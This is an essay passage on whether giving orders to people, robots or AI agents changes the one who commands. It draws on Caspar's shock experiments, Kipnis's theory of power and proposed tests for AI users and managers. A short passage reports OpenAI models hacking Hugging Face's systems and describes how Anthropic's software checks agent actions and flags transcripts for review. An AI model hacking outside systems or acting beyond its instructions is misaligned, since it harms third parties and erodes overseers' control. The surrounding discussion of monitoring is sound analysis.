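### Orders to people and orders to a robot

An experimenter could remove the person being controlled by having participants give orders to a machine. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues did this, but to study whether people feel responsible for harm that someone else carries out.

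Their earlier work used only people. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three who took turns as commander, agent and victim. On each of 60 trials, the commander decided whether the agent should give the victim a real, painful electric shock, and the commander and agent each earned €0.05 per shock. In another condition, the agent decided for herself while the commander watched.

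Women ordered an average of 31.6 shocks as commanders and gave 29.2 as agents deciding for themselves, a small but significant difference. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the difference was reversed, with commanders ordering 31.3 shocks and free agents giving 36.3. In that version, free agents also received orders they could ignore, and only they earned money from the shocks. Together, the two experiments show no sign that giving orders in itself made people harsher.

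Caspar and colleagues also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. When people cause something themselves, they tend to judge the gap between the action and the result as shorter than it was. The real gap between the key press and a tone that accompanied the outcome averaged 500 milliseconds. In the first experiment, agents who chose freely estimated it at 437 milliseconds on average. Commanders estimated it at 477 when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched, so by this measure their sense of agency was about the same in both cases.

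This result seems to conflict with Kipnis's theory, which requires powerholders to see themselves as the cause of what the target does. But when Caspar and colleagues asked directly, commanders said they felt 81.5% responsible, close to the 89% that free agents reported. The timing measure may also depend on moving one's own body, and commanders gave their orders aloud while the agents pressed a key. Kipnis relied on what supervisors said about the causes of their workers' effort, which is closer to the direct question. People may also be more willing to claim responsibility for good output than for someone's pain.

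*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) introduced the robot. Participants again ordered shocks for a small payment. In some rounds a human agent carried out the orders, and in others a simple mechanical device pressed the button. In the remaining rounds, participants only passed on the experimenter's orders to the human agent. A real person received the shocks in every round. The table gives averages for the two experiments, the first with brain scans and the second with electrodes on the scalp.

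| | Human carries out the order | Robot carries out the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks ordered out of 60, first experiment (38 people) | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Shocks ordered out of 60, second experiment (48 people) | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| Felt responsibility, first experiment | 81% | 82% |
| Felt responsibility, second experiment | 76% | 86% |

People were no harsher when they gave orders to a machine. In the second experiment, but not the first, they felt more responsible with the robot, presumably because a machine can't share the blame. The timing measure showed no difference. In the scalp recordings, one brain response to the shocks was stronger when the robot had carried out the order, which again suggests that the victim's pain was no easier to ignore.

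The brain evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The scans could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The analysis also needed trials with and without shocks from each person, so the researchers had to leave out people who ordered almost no shocks or, in the second experiment, almost nothing but shocks. This removed many of the most considerate participants.

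In these experiments, one party obeyed the order and another suffered, so they can't show whether commanding a machine is harmless to the commander when no person is affected. They do show that using a machine as an intermediary did not make people care less about a victim they could see on a screen. Caspar and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt and how much pain they thought the victim felt, but not what they thought of the robot.

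### Targets without a mind

Kipnis's theory gives some reason to think that controlling a mindless thing does not corrupt the powerholder. In his account, powerholders feel contempt for a target because she seems to have lost control of her own behaviour. A crane never had such control, so its driver can take all the credit for what it does without wronging or misjudging it.

People sometimes see a thing as having only a partial mind. In the first experiment of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), 274 American adults rated an imaginary smart assistant called Corion from 0 to 100 on capacities such as having feelings and thinking analytically. These ratings treat perceived mind as a matter of degree and allow for something that seems to think but not feel. This matters because different effects of power may require the target to seem to have different capacities.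 O'Neal's students lowered their opinion of someone's ability to think, which they could do to anything they believed could think, but compassion can weaken only toward something that seems able to feel.

Power may also affect how much mind people see in a target. CU Boulder (2013) reports two experiments by Jason Gwinn, then a doctoral student, with about 300 psychology students. In the first, the researchers randomly made students managers or assistants in a mock hiring task, in which the assistants reviewed applicants' CVs. More power led to more dehumanisation, or seeing others as less than fully human. Since the roles were random, a desire for power can't explain this.

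If so, a powerholder may come to see the person he controls as more like a tool. He would then believe that his control is harmless because he no longer sees anyone it could harm. A researcher can't be reassured by a powerholder's belief that nobody is suffering without knowing whether he held that belief before he had power.

*AI induced dehumanization* reports that people who see a humanlike mind in autonomous agents with social and emotional abilities then judge real people as less human, because their judgement of people moves toward their lower judgement of the agents. This did not happen in the same way when the agents had only strong cognitive abilities, or abilities that no human could have. The experiments tested how people saw the agents, not what happened when people gave them orders, but they suggest that a target without feelings may still affect the person dealing with it.

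### What each change seems to need

The five kinds of corruption don't all require the same things of a target. The table also has a row for growing harshness, in which a powerholder treats the target worse over time. "Data" means researchers found the change when the item was missing, so the item can't be necessary if the finding is sound. "Definition" means the change makes no sense without the item. "Inference" means the answer follows from a theory or from what the studies had in common.

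| Change in the powerholder | Compliance | Credit taken for compliance | A target believed to be a person | Shown distress | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | Probably needed (inference) | Probably needed (inference) | Probably needed (inference) | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) |
| Social distance | Not needed (inference) | Not needed (inference) | Probably needed (inference) | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) |
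| Indifference to distress | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) | Probably needed (inference) | Needed (definition) | Not needed (data) |
| Objectification | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) | Needed (definition) | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) |
| Self-serving conduct | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) | Needed (definition) | Not needed (data) | Not needed (data) |
| Growing harshness | Unclear | Unclear | Probably needed (inference) | Unclear | Perhaps needed (weak data) |

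No table cell that marks an ingredient as needed rests on firm data. One sound experiment can show that a change occurs without an ingredient, but experiments that always include the ingredient can't show that it is essential. For instance, Kipnis's workers and O'Neal's accomplice always complied, so the experiments didn't show what the same supervisors and students would have thought of a target who refused.

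The theory suggests that refusing would protect the target's reputation, at least for intelligence and independence, because a powerholder can't take credit for behaviour he failed to produce. Refusing might not help the target's popularity. The Stanford guards became harsher after the prisoners rebelled. This is the only evidence here that resistance makes a powerholder worse, and too much else was happening in the experiment to rely on it.

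The evidence is also stronger for some effects than for others. The evidence for indifference to distress comes from a study by Van Kleef and colleagues, which measured participants' sense of power but did not manipulate it. The evidence for self-serving conduct comes mainly from Bendahan's study of leaders, whose followers only received what the leader gave them, and Giurge's results only partly agree. The evidence for objectification comes from Gruenfeld's experiments, but Schaerer's results conflict with Gruenfeld's.

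The column about believing the target is a person matters most when the target is mindless, but no data support any of its cells. None of these experiments compared people's opinions of a target they took for a person and one they took for a thing after they had given both the same commands. Caspar's team came closest, but their questions were about the victim and the commander.

An experiment could adapt Kipnis's original task to make the comparison. Every supervisor would receive the same production figures. Some would believe that the workers were employees who needed the money, others that they were volunteers who enjoyed the work, and the rest that a program was doing the work. Within each group, supervisors would be randomly assigned to use orders and penalties or to make only requests. If taking credit for compliance is enough to cause devaluation, supervisors who give orders should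 rate even the program's ability lower than supervisors who make requests do. If Kipnis was right about contempt for people who seem to have lost their free will, the difference should appear for the employees and the volunteers but not for the program. If it appears only for the employees, the more likely cause is the supervisors' belief that they hurt someone.

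## What the findings predict for people who command AI systems every day

Many people are already in the position of a supervisor who believes a program is doing the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software and place orders on request, and the more capable ones, which developers call agents, carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, and describes new agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities.

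Most of those users probably ask a question and read the answer, which is more like looking something up than directing a worker. People who work with agents come closer to managing a staff. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In such work, Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic builds these agents, so few other workplaces are likely to use them as heavily.

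### Whether commanding an AI is power

An assistant usually does what its user asks, but this does not give the user power in Emerson's sense, because an assistant can follow instructions without depending on the user for something it wants. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system wants anything. If a user threatens to switch to a rival product, the company that sells the assistant may lose a customer, but the assistant has no obvious stake.

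The user, on the other hand, may depend on the assistant a good deal. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and her assistant saves her 15 hours a week, while the best rival product would save her 14. Losing the assistant would cost her one hour, or $40, a week. If the company earns $5 a week from her subscription, she would lose $35 a week more than it would if she stopped using the assistant. That gives the company an advantage over her, although the assistant has never refused her anything. If she lost access to all such products, she would lose $600 a week.

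Emerson thought a weaker party could improve its position by giving the stronger party prestige, and an assistant can supply praise without limit. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) quotes Sheilagh, an early-career musician in the United States, who said it felt "like the AI is invested in my growth". She thought AI gave people reassurance they needed. Someone who comes to want that reassurance depends more on the assistant.

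*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, describes a few users who submitted entirely to the AI. They called it "Master", asked its permission and let it judge their relationships and finances, some for more than 100 exchanges. The conversations included role-play, so users' words don't always show what they believed. Where the study found a difference in rank, the AI was most often an expert, mentor or adviser, next most often the user's subordinate, and less often an owner or master. Because the study looked for ways AI might disempower people, it can't show how common these relationships are in ordinary use.

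In French and Raven's terms, a user who takes an AI's advice because it seems to know more is under its expert power. A minute later, the same user may tell it to shorten an email, so the person giving the orders is not always the one with more influence.

However, people can feel powerful without having power, and Wei and Jiao found that this feeling was more closely associated with bolder behaviour than rank was. According to *Power and decision making*, a review of power and AI, people may feel powerful over an AI that resembles a low-power human, such as a digital assistant. In this account, power affects decisions by making people pursue their goals more strongly and by bringing to mind what they expect of a social role. The review does not settle whether feeling powerful over an AI has the same effects as feeling powerful over a person.

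Companies encourage the resemblance by often giving conversational AI low-status job titles (Yanit, 2025, *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*). Some consumers seem to value being in charge. In experiments with almost 2,000 people, shoppers were less willing to adopt an assistant that made more of the decisions, and their sense of power helped to explain the reluctance. Research on voice shopping has found that seeing the assistant as a servant matters for purchases that need little thought. These studies covered adopting assistants and buying things through them, so they don't show how the shoppers treated other people. They suggest that an agent that needs little direction may make its user feel less powerful than a simple assistant does, even if it obeys just as well.

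Much of what people describe is control over their own lives rather than command of a subordinate. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore and also took part in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, said that AI freed up her time. Charmaine, also in Singapore, used it to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and felt that her career grew quickly and that male colleagues began to take her more seriously. If AI mainly gives people this kind of control, the surveys by Cislak and colleagues are a tentative reason to expect less aggression from them.

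### Predictions that could fail

The mechanisms behind the metamorphic effects predict different things for someone who commands an AI that never shows distress. The table lists each mechanism's prediction and a result that would count against it.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking credit for compliance | Users who direct every step rate the AI's ability lower than users who only state the goal, although both receive the same work | The two groups rate the AI alike, or the users who direct every step rate it higher |
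| Disinhibition | People who have just directed an AI act more freely in an unrelated task than people who did similar work alone | The two groups act alike, or those who directed the AI act less freely |
| Weaker response to distress | Commanding the AI does not change how people respond to a person in distress | People who commanded the AI respond less to a stranger's painful story than people who did not |
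| Objectification | Users who could easily replace an AI value it for its usefulness and drop it when a better one appears | Such users stay loyal to an AI they know is less useful |

Kipnis fixed his workers' output in advance, and a test of the first prediction would have to do the same, because a user who gives detailed instructions may improve the work. Anthropic found in its research on Claude Code, its coding agent, that the more understanding a worker brings to the agent, the more quality work the agent can do. An expert who takes some of the credit may therefore be right. Researchers can tell whether giving orders by itself lowers the user's opinion of the AI only if the output is identical.

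The question put to users also needs careful wording. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) separates a person's sense of agency over the computer's response from that over the final consequences, and treats the specificity of the instruction as a further influence. A programmer may feel that he made an agent start working but not that he wrote the program it produced, and the feeling of having written it matters more for Kipnis's theory.

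As AI agents become more independent, their users should have less to take credit for. Research on whether an artificial agent's presence affects people as a bystander's does found that people felt less agency when the agent could also act. In PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, Le, one of the researchers, says that people think about what the agent might do, which interferes with their own decision. But a timing measure like the one Caspar and colleagues used suggested a stronger sense of agency. The agent in this research was a partner that might act, so an assistant that waits for orders may not have the same effect.

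Kipnis's theory therefore predicts that someone who tells a chatbot how to write every sentence will devalue the AI more than someone who gives an agent a goal and returns the next day. The effect should weaken if agents do more of the work from general requests, as they have at Anthropic.

At Anthropic's scale, people also see very little of what the agents do. According to Mint, software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human. A supervisor who never sees an agent comply has few occasions to attribute its compliance to his orders, although he might still take credit for what the whole system produced.

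That month, software blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion the company analysed. These figures don't measure disobedience, because an agent can attempt something forbidden while following its instructions, and an agent that refuses an order may do nothing that needs blocking. Agents do sometimes act in ways their makers did not want. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A user whose agent does something he never asked for will find it hard to believe that his orders explain everything it does.

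The second prediction, about disinhibition, has to be tested with an unrelated task because rudeness to an AI is poor evidence of power. People may insult a chatbot because they are angry and expect no consequences, without feeling powerful. If directing an AI disinhibits people as approach-inhibition theory implies, they should also become more willing to turn off an irritating fan or speak up in a meeting.

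*Facing Alexa, the powerful lower their guard* (2020) hints at this. When Amazon's voice assistant Alexa seemed more human, people with a high sense of power worried less about their privacy, while people with a low sense of power worried more. This fits the theory's claim that powerful people pay less attention to threats. But the study treated the sense of power as something users already had, so it does not show that giving Alexa orders makes anyone feel powerful or less careful.

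Compassion is harder to test because the prediction is that it won't change, and a study with too few people would seem to confirm that. Researchers would need enough participants to rule out any drop large enough to matter. They could ask some people to direct an AI assistant for several weeks and others to do the same work without one. Each person would then listen to a stranger describe a painful experience, as in the study by Van Kleef and colleagues.

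The prediction also applies only to systems that show no distress. If a company gave its assistant a voice that sounds hurt after an insult, a user who believes the voice is only an imitation might get used to ignoring signs of distress. A distressed colleague would sound similar enough for that habit to carry over. A user who responded kindly to the voice would be practising the opposite habit.

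If an AI has no interests, seeing it purely as a tool is not corruption, since a user who replaces one translation program with a better one has not overlooked any human qualities. Some users already see AI differently. Sheilagh felt that an AI cared about her progress, and one message in *Who's in Charge?* reads "I cannot live without you Master".

These users do not refute the prediction, however, because it concerns people with power, and someone who can't live without an AI depends on it heavily. Attachment among users who could switch to another system without losing anything would be much better evidence against it.

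### From the assistant to the employee

Low opinions of an assistant matter mostly if they affect how people treat one another. Whether habits formed with an assistant carry over to people probably depends on how similar the two situations are. Until recently, giving an order to a computer looked very different from giving one to a colleague. At its 2026 developer conference, OpenAI opened ChatGPT as a shared workspace for people and agents. A manager may soon type "redo this by noon" to an agent and then assign the next job to an employee in the same window.

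Of the four changes in the table, curtness seems most likely to spread in this way. A manager can pick it up without forming an opinion of the agent, because the agent gives the same answer whether or not he says please. Taking credit is less likely to spread, since he would have to believe that his orders explain an employee's work. His opinion of the employee will probably depend mainly on how he directs her. He would start to see her as a tool, as he sees the agent, only if he stopped seeing the difference between the two.

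The employee may also suffer by comparison with AI agents. An agent may draft a report in ten minutes at midnight, while she needs two days and asks why the report is necessary. Her manager may rate her lower than he did a year ago, although her work has not changed. Festa's experiment makes this more plausible, because reported performance mattered far more in it than leadership style. If so, a manager who never gave an agent an order could still devalue his staff after seeing what agents can do.

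If the findings on AI-induced dehumanization hold in offices, a warm, chatty assistant could lower people's view of one another more than a plain, obedient one. A theory based on command would not predict this.

An experiment in a large firm could compare these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign team leaders to spend three months directing agents step by step, giving agents only goals, or working without agents. The leaders' human staff, who would not know about the groups, would report every week how the leaders spoke to them and whether they gave credit for good work. If staff in the first two groups reported similar treatment, but worse than in the third, comparison with the agents would be a more likely cause than the habit of giving detailed orders.

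### Power over people through a machine

Managers can also use AI to exercise power over people directly. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, point out that AI can interview and hire workers, evaluate them, set their pay and negotiate deals. Users can also tell an assistant how to do these things and so choose the ethical values that govern its behaviour, which could bypass existing social checks. A manager who wants to reject older applicants may hesitate to tell a human recruiter, who could object or report him. He might instead tell a program to favour "recent graduates" without discussing it with anyone.

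These managers have social power in Emerson's sense because the applicants and employees depend on them, even though the AI itself needs nothing. Giving orders through a robot did not make Caspar's participants harsher, but they could see the victim. A manager who sets a rule for 400 applicants may never see any of them. If compassion depends on noticing distress, not seeing the people affected could weaken it even if the manager is no more callous than before.

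Software may also remove the encounters that Tost expected to make managers feel responsible. If an agent reads an employee's request for time off to look after her sick father, checks the rota and approves it, the manager may never learn that the father is ill, and so miss a reminder that she depends on him.

AI agents could increase that dependence too. In the earlier example of the supervisor with four workers, replacing one worker cost him $50 a week in output, while losing the job cost the worker $300. Suppose an agent can cover most of a missing worker's tasks, so the supervisor's loss falls to $10. Suppose also that other firms hire less because they have agents, and the worker's best alternative falls from $500 to $400 a week. Losing the job then costs the worker $400, and the supervisor's advantage rises from $250 to $390.

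If power changes the people who hold it, the supervisor could treat the four workers worse because he can now do without them, even if he has never commanded an AI himself. The balance could also shift toward the workers, since one who uses agents to set up her own business would depend on him less.

### Reasons to expect little carry-over

People may keep the way they treat machines separate from the way they treat other people. A driver can swear at his car all the way to work and then greet his colleagues politely, because he knows that they have feelings and the car doesn't. The more firmly users believe that an AI has no mind, the more an insult to it should resemble an insult to a car. On this view, the people most at risk are those who half-believe that the system is a person and still enjoy ordering it around.

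Some systems can also refuse a request or end an abusive conversation. This breaks the pattern of unfailing compliance and may remind users that others set limits. By Emerson's rule, it gives the system little power, since users can usually open a new conversation within seconds. A refusal could also provoke users, as the prisoners' rebellion seems to have provoked the Stanford guards. But a closed chat is mostly a nuisance, while the rebellion threatened the guards' control over the whole prison.

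Users may even practise good manners on machines. Someone who thanks an agent 20 times a day uses the same words with her colleagues, and she may keep the habit more for their benefit than the agent's. A survey would have trouble showing that the practice carries over to people, because polite people are probably polite to everything. Suppose 60 of 100 managers are polite to their staff, and 80% of those 60 thank their agents, compared with 20% of the other 40. Then 48 of the 56 managers who thank their agents (86%) are polite to staff, compared with 12 of the 44 who don't (27%). The survey would find this gap even if thanking agents had no effect on how managers treat their staff.

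To test whether the way managers address AI agents affects how they treat staff, a firm could require half of its managers to phrase every request to the agents politely and let the other half write as they like. If courtesy carries over, staff should notice a difference within a few months, and it should be largest among managers who were curt before the study began. If staff notice no difference, either managers keep their behavior toward agents separate from their behavior toward staff, or typing "please" because a program demands it doesn't form a habit.
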